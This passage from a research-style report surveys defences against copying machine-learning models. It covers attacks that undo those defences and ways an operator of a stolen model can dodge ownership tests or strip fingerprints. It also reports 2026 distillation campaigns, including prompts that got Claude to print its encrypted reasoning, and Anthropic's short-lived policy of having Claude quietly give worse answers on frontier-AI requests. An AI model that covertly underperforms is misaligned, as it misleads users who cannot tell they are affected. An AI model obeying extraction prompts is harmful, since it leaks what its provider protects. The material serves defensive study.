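| Reconstructs with Partial Bayes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
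| *Original's accuracy* | 92.7% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 90.0% |

ModelGuard-W is a version of ModelGuard that chooses the most harmful probabilities it can without changing the top class. Against a copier who picked the best response to each defence, no defence in the table lowered the copy's accuracy by more than about three points.

CIFAR-10 is a poor test of whether Adaptive Misinformation can be undone, because the defence had cost the copier only four points to begin with. House numbers are nothing like the copier's pictures, so the detector had probably learned little about them. On birds there was more protection to lose. These are the results of Tang and colleagues, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs as queries:

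| What the copier does with the answers | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction Poisoning | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses them as received | 71.3% | 52.1% | 49.9% | 53.0% |
| Keeps the top class | 49.1% | 27.3% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Reconstructs with D-DAE | 71.3% | 39.1% | 60.9% | 45.5% |
| Reconstructs with D-DAE+ | 71.3% | 53.4% | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| Reconstructs with Partial Bayes | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 55.6% |

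D-DAE undid about half of the damage that Prediction Poisoning did to the copy, but made the copy worse when the defence was Adaptive Misinformation. This supports Kariyappa and Qureshi's argument that a false answer should be unrelated to the true one, since a network can learn to recover the true answer only if the false one contains some information about it.

The Partial Bayes attack, which seems to refute this by bringing the copy back to 71.6%, the undefended level, had help that a real copier would lack. To keep the attack's table of made-up answers to a manageable size, Tang and colleagues drew them from near the true answers to the copier's own queries. They argue that this is fair because the copier doesn't know which entry belongs to which picture, and because they kept the entries from being too close to the truth. For birds, however, their formula puts the entries very close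 to the truth, with a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points for a true probability of 40%.

Against Adaptive Misinformation, such a table probably lets the copier look up the true answers. Each false answer depends on the picture, so it identifies the picture, and the entries stored beside it are slightly blurred copies of that picture's true answer. D-DAE+ used the same table but had to learn a general rule for turning false answers into true ones, and it gained only 1.3 points, which fits this explanation. Partial Bayes is therefore an upper limit on what copiers could achieve, and D-DAE better indicates what they can do now.

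The two groups report very different scores on the bird data, although they used the same datasets, architecture and number of queries. Chen and colleagues report 80.8% for the copy of the undefended classifier and 77.1% for the copy made under Adaptive Misinformation. Both groups found the same pattern for D-DAE, though. In Chen and colleagues' results, it raised the copy's score from 67.2% to 78.8% under Prediction Poisoning but changed it little under Adaptive Misinformation, from 77.1% to 76.5%.

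ModelGuard-S, the other version of ModelGuard, prevents reconstruction by giving many different true answers the same altered one. For each class, the service keeps a list of answers it has already returned. It gives a new query the first answer on the list that is close enough to the true one, and adds the true answer to the list if none is. The copier can't tell which true answer lay behind the one it received. For *N* queries and *C* classes, Tang and colleagues prove that the expected total squared error of any reconstruction is at least

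(*NC* / 2π*e*) · exp(2*h* / *NC*),

where *h* is the uncertainty (the entropy) that remains about the true answers once the copier has seen the altered ones. In the bird test, none of the attacks got the copy above 55.6%. The top class still gets through, however, so on CIFAR-10 the best copy reached 85.4%.

### Leaving planted marks behind

The copier may also want to remove marks that the owner planted to expose a copy, and Zhu and colleagues showed that some of these are easy to remove. They studied marks that a dataset's owner puts into its pictures so that any network trained on them can be recognised. In their experiments, the thief first trained a teacher network on the stolen dataset, and the teacher picked up the marks. The thief then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated photographs and kept only the student.

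The experiments covered eleven kinds of mark on two datasets. The owner's test identified every teacher but none of the students. BadNets teaches a network to give a chosen answer when a small pattern appears. On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures with the pattern that got this answer fell from 100% to 1.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by one to four points, depending on the mark.

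Zhu and colleagues explain that a usable mark must be absent from other datasets and rare in ordinary pictures. Unrelated photographs therefore almost never activate it, so the student isn't trained on the marked behaviour. They also added the check against a public model and trained the student to ignore small disturbances, but most of the removal seems to come from using unrelated pictures. With Narcissus, one of the hardest marks to remove, the teacher gave the planted answer 87.3% of the time. A student trained on randomly chosen ImageNet photographs gave it 7.9% of the time, and one trained on carefully chosen photographs gave it 4.6% of the time.

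A mark survives if the unrelated pictures contain it. In one test, the owner guessed which collection the thief would use, took 500 photographs of a fish called the tench from it, and planted them as a mark with the label "plane". An older selection method put 254 tench pictures in the student's training set, and the student then labelled 70.2% of tench as planes. Zhu and colleagues' method selected fewer than ten, and the student labelled 17.4% of tench as planes.

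They also tested a mark designed to pass from teacher to student, which required the owner to control the teacher's training. They call this unrealistic for a stolen dataset, but a company that deploys its own model normally has that control. At the strongest setting, the student gave the planted answer for 94.4% of triggered pictures, but an independent network did so for 92.9%, which makes the mark useless as evidence of copying. At a weaker setting, the figures were 78.5% and 71.7%, which is hardly better.

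These thieves had the teacher on their own computers, whereas a copier has only a service's answers. The difference matters little for the basic result, because Knockoff Nets also trains a copy on answers to unrelated pictures. But the result applies to marks tied to secret inputs, and doesn't show that a copier can shed marks spread through ordinary answers, as in Neural Honeytrace or the HoneypotNet defence of Wang and colleagues. Those marks are meant to carry over to copies trained on unrelated pictures.

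### What the copier pays

Keeping only the top class requires no extra queries but lowers accuracy, mostly on tasks with many classes. When Tang and colleagues tested this on copies of undefended models, accuracy fell by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 22 on birds. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, removing planted marks lowered accuracy more on specialist data than on everyday photographs. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points for facial expressions and by 5 to 6 for medical scans.

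Reconstruction mainly requires knowledge of the defence. Chen and colleagues argue that reconstruction takes a lot of computation because it needs many models, but the amount looks modest. Tang and colleagues trained 20 small models for D-DAE and ran all their experiments on a server with a single graphics card. An owner could make the attack harder by keeping the defence secret, though D-DAE's first step is designed to identify it.

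Averaging answers and discarding false ones both take extra queries. Sending five versions of each of 50,000 pictures takes 250,000 queries, which would cost $250 to $500 at the 2018 prices that Orekondy and colleagues quoted, instead of $50 to $100 for one version of each. Kariyappa and colleagues did not test whether 250,000 different pictures would have made a better copy for the same money. If a defence falsifies 95% of the answers and the copier can recognise all the false ones, getting 50,000 true answers takes a million queries and costs $1,000 to $2,000. The true answers would also come from the pictures closest to the target model's training data, so the copy would learn from a narrower set.

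Such sums won't deter anyone from copying a valuable model. The extra queries matter more if the service limits or monitors its accounts. A million queries is twenty times Model-Guardian's limit of 50,000 for suspicious accounts, and sending five near-identical pictures in a row could trigger a detector such as PRADA, which flags unusual distances between a user's queries.

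## Whether the operator of a copy can recognise the test queries

To test whether a rival's dog classifier is a copy, the owner of the original has to send queries to the rival's service, whose operator can inspect each one before answering. Stranger queries are easier for the operator to spot, but an innocent model is also less likely to match the planted answers to them. If the owner planted random breeds as the answers to abstract paintings, the operator can guess that no customer would send a painting, and can refuse the query or name a breed at random. Ordinary dog photographs are less conspicuous, but independent classifiers mostly agree about them, so a match proves little unless the planted answer is wrong, and a wrong answer to an ordinary photograph can itself reveal the test.

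### Detectors for test queries

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, trained the first detector for such queries. In their setup, the operator of a stolen photograph classifier removes its last layer, so that the network turns each picture into a list of features. A small second network then learns from those features to separate camera photographs from abstract images. Training it takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Detectors built this way on five classifiers were 93% to 96% accurate. The operator answers a flagged query with a random class, because a refusal might make the owner suspicious.

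This hides the copy less well than those figures suggest. If the detector misses 7% of test queries and the model has ten classes, about 16% of the answers will still match, compared with 10% by chance. Over 400 test queries that is 65 matches instead of 40, a gap of about four standard deviations. With 1,000 classes, chance matches almost disappear, and the queries the detector misses would be enough on their own to identify the copy. The detector's task was also easy because the operator had guessed what kind of picture the owner would use.

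Hitaj and Mancini also tried a method that needs no detector, in which the operator steals several models from different owners and returns their majority vote. When the operator combined seven stolen digit classifiers, each owner recovered about 25% of its planted answers. With three classifiers, each recovered 34%. Each owner had only ten test images, so two or three matches were not enough to prove copying. With 100 images, the same rates would give about 25 or 34 matches, and an independent ten-class model would almost never produce as many as 24.

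*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested detection of the test queries on 55 image classifiers, combining 11 ways of planting answers with five datasets. The operator of the stolen model has half of the dataset's test images and uses them to train one autoencoder per class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then restores it. The stolen model classifies each query, and the autoencoder for that class tries to restore it. If the restored picture differs too much from the query, the operator treats the query as a test.

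Detection accuracy was at least 85% for 38 of the 55 models. These are the results for five of the 11 methods, on equal numbers of test inputs and ordinary pictures, so that guessing would score 50%:

| Test inputs | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with added noise | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Abstract images | 99.5% | 87.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
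| Pictures from an unrelated dataset | 98.3% | 97.9% | 49.7% | 39.4% | 86.7% |
| Entangled marks | 98.6% | 92.2% | 52.5% | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| Pictures like the training images | 62.5% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% | 82.0% |

Accuracy on an even mixture doesn't show how many customers the operator would mislead. A score of 85% could mean flagging 70% of test inputs and no ordinary pictures, or flagging all the test inputs and 30% of ordinary pictures. At 39.4%, the detector must have flagged at least a fifth of ordinary pictures, although Lee and colleagues had set its thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of the pictures used to train the autoencoders. On Tiny ImageNet, each autoencoder trained on only about 25 pictures.

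Lee and colleagues judged only the method in the last row robust to detection, and they recommend drawing test inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Oddly, the detector still recognised some of these inputs, probably because of their planted labels. If the model labels a stop sign "speed limit", the speed-limit autoencoder has to restore a stop sign and does it badly, so the query can stand out even though the image is familiar. The method had another weakness: copies trained on the original's answers gave at most 2% of the planted ones.

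How well an operator can detect test queries also depends on its own data, as Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *WAFFLE*, found. They studied federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own devices and each ends up with a copy. The server plants answers to 100 images of patterns on random noise. To recognise these, dishonest clients train a detector on their own pictures, with Tiny ImageNet photographs as stand-ins for test queries. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

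| Clients pooling their data | Representative data: tests caught / ordinary pictures flagged | Skewed data: tests caught / ordinary pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% / 0.8% | 89.5% / 53.0% |
| 10 | 94.7% / 2.5% | 90.8% / 19.7% |
| 50 | 80.0% / 0.6% | 84.0% / 4.8% |

A client with skewed data, for example mostly pictures of ships, doesn't know what the other customers' queries look like, so its detector flags half of them. By answering flagged queries at random, even a single client with representative data could bring the matches down to about 42 out of 100, below the 47 that Tekgul and colleagues required as proof. That standard was extremely strict, because an independent model would reach even 42 matches less than once in a quadrillion tests.

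A copier who had only cat pictures would therefore struggle to recognise test queries for a dog classifier. This may change once the service attracts customers, because the operator can train a detector on the photographs they submit.

### Energy scores and test inputs from a single image

An operator can also look for test queries without training anything, by using the class scores that the copy computes before turning them into probabilities. Energy-based detection, which dates from 2020, combines these scores into one number,

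*E*(*x*) = −log Σ over *k* of e^(*sₖ*(*x*)),

where *sₖ*(*x*) is the score for class *k*. A familiar picture usually gives at least one class a high score, which makes the energy low, so the operator flags queries with high energy. Suppose a classifier with only two breeds gives a husky photograph the scores 12 and 10, and a cat the scores 3 and 1. Both pictures get the same probabilities, 88% and 12%, but their energies are −12.1 and −3.1. Energy can therefore separate pictures that look identical to a detector based on the top probability.

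In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) checked their own test inputs against this detector. They cut one detailed photograph, such as a busy Japanese street, into thousands of small crops, which they rotate, shear and recolour. They add a secret trigger pattern to a tenth of the crops and adjust the original model with much the same loss as HoneypotNet's, so that it keeps its old answers for plain crops and assigns triggered ones to a target class. Marking lowered the model's accuracy by up to three percentage points. Copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier made with Knockoff Nets put 91% to 95% of the triggered crops in the target class, compared with 5% for an unmarked model. On CIFAR-100, copies put 70% of the crops in the target class with one trigger but 6% with another.

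The crops lie close to the training images in the network's features, so they should be hard to recognise. The results for energy-based detection were:

| Task | Average energy, familiar pictures | Average energy, test crops | AUROC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −5.3 | −14.0 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, first trigger | −14.3 | −13.5 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, second trigger | −13.9 | −12.0 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
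| Traffic signs (GTSRB), first trigger | −8.6 | −8.3 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), second trigger | −8.3 | −8.4 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

AUROC is the probability that a random test crop scores as more suspicious than a random familiar picture, so guessing gives 0.5. The precision–recall area is roughly the share of flagged queries that are tests, averaged over thresholds. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of test queries in the mixture.

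On CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, detection was mostly close to chance. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the test crops had lower energy than customers' photographs, and the usual rule treats lower energy as more familiar. The averages suggest that the AUROC of 0.82 applies only to an operator who flags unusually low energy. An operator who followed the usual rule would flag customers' queries more often than the owner's. By the same reasoning, the AUROC of 0.36 for CIFAR-100 would become 0.64 under the usual rule, slightly better than chance.

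The low energy probably comes from the planting. The adjustment trains the network to give the target class a very high score whenever the input contains the trigger, and high scores mean low energy.

### A few test queries among many ordinary ones

Yu and colleagues argue from the precision–recall area of 0.21 that an operator would find it very hard to filter out test crops mixed with other queries. A count shows why rarity matters. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 are tests:

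| Operator's detector | Tests caught | Customers' queries flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One WAFFLE client, representative data | 64 | 799 | 1 in 13 |
| One WAFFLE client, skewed data | 90 | 52,947 | 1 in 590 |
| 85% accurate on both kinds of query | 85 | 14,985 | 1 in 180 |
| AUROC of 0.82, set to flag 5% of customers' queries | 35 | 4,995 | 1 in 140 |

The last row assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. As with SAME, nearly all the flags are false alarms when customers send most of the queries. An operator who closed the account behind every flagged query would lose hundreds of customers.

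The operator can, though, give a random answer to every flagged query without knowing which flags are correct. If it is willing to do this to 0.8% of its customers' queries, the first detector catches 64 tests out of 100, however many customers there are. So the rarity of tests protects the owner against responses that take a lot of work for each flag, such as inspecting queries by hand, but not against random answers, which take almost none. A better measure of the danger is how many tests the operator can catch at a false-alarm rate its customers will tolerate. In the last row, 65 of the 100 tests still get through, which is ample. To catch 90, that detector would have to flag half of all customers' queries.

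Like a copier, the owner has to make its queries look like a customer's, and it can use the same tricks, such as spreading them over several accounts. It also has to save some queries for later because, as Hitaj and Mancini point out, once the operator has seen the test queries in a public check, it can train the copy to forget them.

### Language models under a hostile operator

Nasery and colleagues ran the most thorough test on language models, attacking ten schemes for planting or finding secret pairs of prompts and answers. They used Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and mostly 16 or 128 pairs each. In these tests, the operator has the model's parameters and knows the scheme, but doesn't know the secret pairs or have an equally good model to rephrase the answers.

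Three of the schemes, RoFL, ProFLingo and MergePrint, search for strings that make a model give a chosen answer. The strings tend to be jumbles of word fragments, sometimes from several alphabets. The operator runs each prompt through a small language model and calculates its log-perplexity,

−(1/*n*) Σ over *i* of log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the small model gives to each word or word fragment *xᵢ* after the ones before it. Natural sentences score low and jumbles score high. Refusing prompts above a threshold blocked all the test queries with almost no effect on ordinary ones.

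Making the prompt look natural defeats this filter. *PromptCARE* (Yao, Lou and colleagues, 2023), which protects prompts rather than models, similarly disguises a secret word by replacing it with a synonym and putting that in the middle of a sentence, in case the operator filters it out. But for seven of the ten schemes, Nasery and colleagues attacked the answer without examining the prompt.

Six of those seven train the model to memorise its answers. A language model chooses each word according to its probability, and a memorised answer is usually the most probable. In the simplest attack, the operator bans the most probable words for the first few steps. If the planted answer is "Paris", the model may then write "paris", or "The capital of France is Paris". A stronger version also bans similar spellings. The strongest generates several possible answers in advance and suppresses words that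 recur across them.

Banning words in every answer would make the model worse at factual questions. The operator can limit the damage by banning a word only when the model is unusually confident in it, because memorised answers tend to have higher probabilities than ordinary ones. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result, where test crops had unusually low energy. The owner can't easily avoid the problem by planting the answers more weakly, because further training would then erase them more readily.

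The table gives the results under looser matching, which accepts the planted answer, or its key word, anywhere in the reply. Usefulness is the average score on four benchmarks of instruction-following, mathematics and factual knowledge:

| Scheme | What the operator does | Test queries that fail | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprints | Suppresses likely answers | 100% | under 5% |
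| Perinucleus | Suppresses likely answers | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Suppresses likely answers | 100% | about 5% |
| Chain-and-Hash | Suppresses likely answers | 95% | under 6% |
| FPEdit | Suppresses likely answers | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF, with four rewordings of each question | Suppresses recurring words | about 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | almost none |
| RoFL, ProFLingo, MergePrint | Refuses unnatural prompts | 100% | almost none |
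| Domain-specific watermarks | Learns and suppresses favoured words | 65% | 8% |

The last scheme makes the model favour certain word pairs when it writes about a subject such as health. Some of this preference also appeared in other text, so the operator could learn from that text which pairs to avoid.

These failure rates exaggerate how often the operator would escape, because an owner doesn't need every answer to match. Chain-and-Hash pairs each question with a random word, so a 5% survival rate leaves about six matches out of 128, which is hard to explain by chance. EditMF teaches the model facts about nonexistent novels, and a Llama model that still names the invented hero in five of 16 cases has almost certainly learned them from the owner. With domain-specific watermarks, 35 of 100 replies still passed a statistical test that about one in 100 unmarked replies would pass. Only the attacks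 that stopped every match clearly defeat the owner.

Nasery and colleagues recommend prompts that are indistinguishable from a user's and answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise against requiring an exact match, and recommend making the prompt-answer pairs independent so that an operator who finds one can't work out the rest. The first two recommendations bring back the risk of a match from a model that isn't a copy.

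### Test queries that accuse an innocent model

A dishonest owner can exploit such matches by preparing queries that falsely incriminate models that are not copies. Szyller and colleagues' time-stamped commitments prevent an accuser from choosing the queries after seeing the suspect model. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that an accuser can succeed even if it commits to the queries before the suspect model exists.

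The accuser takes a picture *x* and a wrong label *y′*, and looks for a small change *r* that minimises

*L*(*F*(*x* + *r*), *y′*) + *α*‖*r*‖,

where *F* is its own model. The first term pushes the model towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the change small. Such changes often fool other models trained for the same task. The accuser registers the altered pictures as if it had planted their labels, waits for a competitor to launch a model, and demands a test. Liu and colleagues succeeded against all five schemes they tried, including those of Adi's, Jia's and Szyller's groups, and against Amazon's Rekognition image service. The binomial calculation gives no protection here, because the accuser only pretends to have drawn the labels at random.

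The number of matches a judge requires also matters. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set it before any claim arrives. The judge can train independent models and take their highest match rate, which makes false accusations easy. It can make real copies and take their lowest rate, which helps thieves escape. Or it can average the two groups, which they consider the most sensible choice in practice.

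Ordinary-looking queries can incriminate innocent models even more simply. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, examined fingerprints that compare two models' outputs, and altered pictures to make them unusually *easy* to classify:

*x̄* = *x* − *γ* · sign(∇*J*(*x*)),

where *J* is the model's loss and *γ* a small step. Any good classifier gives such a picture the same confident answer. With one fingerprinting method, ModelDiff, the average distance between independent dog-breed classifiers fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Models that really derived from the original averaged 0.108, so the independent ones now looked more like copies than the copies did.

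Their remedy is to compare the suspect with a fixed signature instead of with the original's answers. The owner chooses a signature *F*, a list of values that are each 1 or −1, and adjusts its test pictures until the original model's outputs reproduce it. It then registers the model and the fingerprint with a trusted third party, which records the date. In a dispute, the third party sends the pictures to the suspect *M* and checks whether

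average over test pictures *x* of dist(*g*(*M*(*x*)), *F*) ≤ *τ*,

where *g* turns the outputs into a list of the same length as *F*, and *τ* is the largest distance that counts as a match. Easy pictures no longer help an accuser, because general agreement between classifiers doesn't reproduce an arbitrary signature. In tests by Shao and colleagues, this blocked every false claim, accused no independent model and still identified every reused one. It does require an institution that both sides trust, and the law doesn't yet provide for one.

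When the accuser claims to have planted marks in its model, a judge can also ask both sides for a working model without any marks. Lee and colleagues suggest this check for disputes in which a thief has added its own mark to a stolen model, since only the real owner has an unmarked version. It should also help against an accuser who used the method of Liu and colleagues, because pictures designed to fool every model for a task will probably fool the accuser's own "unmarked" model too. The check can't help with fingerprints, which the owner finds in the model rather than plants. In those cases, the judge would have to try the accuser's queries on independent models before trusting a match.

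## Whether the approach carries over to large language models

A picture of a cat is out of distribution for a dog classifier, but it is much harder to find a query that is out of distribution for a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Honest users may send it a tax form, a Finnish poem and a crash log full of random characters within the same minute, and they expect a proper answer to each. Some of the oddest inputs come from honest users, such as programmers who send garbled text to track down an encoding error.

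Someone copying an assistant has little reason to send odd queries, because they want long, good replies to useful questions. Nonsense queries worked against the classifiers that Krishna and colleagues copied because the copier needed only a label or a short answer for each. Kariyappa and Qureshi based the case for misleading answers on a shortage of familiar inputs, but useful questions are easy to find or write, so that shortage hardly exists for assistants. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank's account of the problem, distinguishes a distillation attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract a model's capabilities against the provider's terms. A single prompt rarely reveals that intent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry body's brief, also warns that distillation's legitimate uses make it difficult to act against copiers without discouraging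 other customers.

Wrong answers are also more dangerous from an assistant than from an image classifier. A dog owner who gets "dachshund" for a rare breed has one bad label and can see that it is wrong. An assistant's user might get 300 lines of code with one comparison reversed, or a medicine dose ten times too high, written fluently and with no probability attached. If the assistant is working as an agent, it may act on the mistake before anyone reads it. Suppose a service receives a million honest requests and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, the rate at which Mei and colleagues compared detectors for image models. If the service answered every flagged request falsely, it would give 50,000 deliberately false answers to honest users who wouldn't know they had been misled.

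### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude on a large scale. By its count, they had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company accused | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replacements for politically sensitive questions |
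| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, and coordination of tools |

Anthropic says that it traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

These are among the abilities that paying customers use most, so the queries looked ordinary. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give conclusions "grounded in real data" with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but Anthropic noticed it because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

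The copiers made these signals harder to detect by spreading their queries across many accounts. They averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, far below the 50,000 queries after which Model-Guardian first considers closing one. A single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Account-level detectors such as D-ADD, which Mei's group built for image models, would have had to analyse many accounts together to detect the pattern.

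Khilar's calculation for a copier who wants only one subject favours the owner here, because tens of thousands of near-identical data-analysis prompts stand out in an assistant's mixed traffic even if each one is normal. With a general assistant, the owner can therefore detect copying less reliably from unfamiliar queries, but more reliably from a concentration of queries on one subject.

Anthropic's accusation was one of several that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a letter of 12 February in which OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

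By September, copiers were buying logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This gave them data without having to send queries themselves. The logs came from real customers with legitimate accounts, so a query filter has nothing to detect. A misleading answer could reach the copier only if the service had first given it to an honest user. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* also describes a case, reported by Anthropic, in which queries to Moonshot's Kimi models reached Claude. Such queries come from people with real questions, which is the situation Atli and colleagues predicted for image classifiers in 2019.

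China's government rejects the accusations and has promised countermeasures if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers. Later in the year, Anthropic also accused Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Other critics object to the accusers' own conduct. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and had received no reply by publication.

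People also disagree about how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefit as very uneven. It can be large for an ability that a laboratory has no process for training, but most distillation is "rather benign" work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models.

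### Withholding the reasoning

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new methods had cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Copiers value this text most because it shows how the model reached an answer and gives a copy much more to imitate than the answer alone.

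Customers who build software on Claude receive this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks" and send the blocks back with their next message so Claude can continue where it left off. Copiers got around the encryption by editing the conversation that came before a block, sending it back, and getting Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. Some of their prompts were crude, such as one quoted by Tom's Hardware in which the copier describes a debugging session and tells Claude to output its earlier reasoning "exactly character for character".

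Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy. The service returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. This rule applies to every account on the newest two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several others. On most of these models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a copier whose account Anthropic has closed can't reuse its blocks from an unlinked one.

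This check doesn't require judging whether a query is unusual. The second line of defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning, which takes some judgement. Anthropic reports that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The company has also closed tens of thousands of accounts so far, and it caps usage and charges persistent offenders for the queries it blocks.

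The 90 to 99% figure is the fall in what Reuters quotes as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" (a token is a word or part of a word). It does not measure the quality of the copies. It also excludes final answers, which remain available to anyone with an account, and presumably includes only the extraction that Anthropic can recognise, which would leave out purchased logs. Anthropic calls the evidence early. A copier who loses 90% of the data also loses less than 90% of the benefit. With one fiftieth of the queries, Krishna and colleagues' copy for yes-or-no questions still kept nearly half of its lead over always giving the more common answer.

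A copier can also get something like the model's reasoning without breaking any encryption. According to Anthropic's February post, DeepSeek showed Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the steps behind them. Claude gives these steps in an ordinary reply, and although they may differ from the reasoning it actually used, the copier can still train a model on them. Anthropic says it has classifiers for such requests too, but a teacher who asks for a worked solution is making nearly the same request.

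OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their methods to recover reasoning from an earlier exchange. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Because the attackers could adapt, this is better evidence than most tests of image defences provide, but the test measured whether they could steal reasoning, not whether they could copy the model. OpenAI treats final responses, reasoning summaries and records of tool use as the baseline that a copier can collect anyway.

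Like Adaptive Misinformation, these defences target something that copiers need and customers can do without, in this case the exact wording of the reasoning. The owner can withhold that wording from everyone without first deciding who is a copier.

Mistakes also harm honest users less than they would under a system of misleading answers. If the 0.1% is a share of honest requests, a million such requests would produce up to 1,000 false alarms. The users affected would see that something had gone wrong and could rephrase the request or complain, whereas a system of misleading answers would give them false information that they would trust.

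Developers who shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change tools midway have good reasons to edit the context, but the protection forces some of them to rebuild their software. They can instead let the service drop the affected blocks, but Claude then loses its earlier reasoning and may have to write much more text. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue.

A real disadvantage of visible refusals is that a copier who receives an error learns what to change and can reword the prompt until it passes. If the copier receives a plausible wrong answer instead, they may not realise that anything has happened. Anthropic publicly weighed this disadvantage in June 2026, over a different set of restrictions.

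### The invisible limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a controversial passage from the card. Anthropic would make Claude less effective, without telling the user, on requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. It might alter the prompt, use a steering vector to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

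These limits applied to people who asked Claude for help with building a model, whatever they did with its replies, so they were not a defence against distillation. Anthropic's stated concern was that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. The system card contrasts the limits with the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation attempts, which users could see. But the limits are the closest thing to a public trial of a major assistant covertly giving worse answers.

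The trial lasted about two days. Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had a different complaint, suggesting that a laboratory worried about self-improving AI should stop using its best model for frontier research itself and let everyone else have it.

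Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see this each time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for hiding the limits at first. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them and they have to be robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and could be released quickly with very few false positives. It had since come to see this as "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restrictions, which Willison wanted it to drop.

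The argument for invisible limits closely resembles the argument for misleading answers, since both work best if the recipient can't detect them. The estimate that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic did not calm the critics, because a low rate reassures people only if they can tell whether they are affected. A researcher who got a poor answer about chip design had no way to know whether the limits had caused it.

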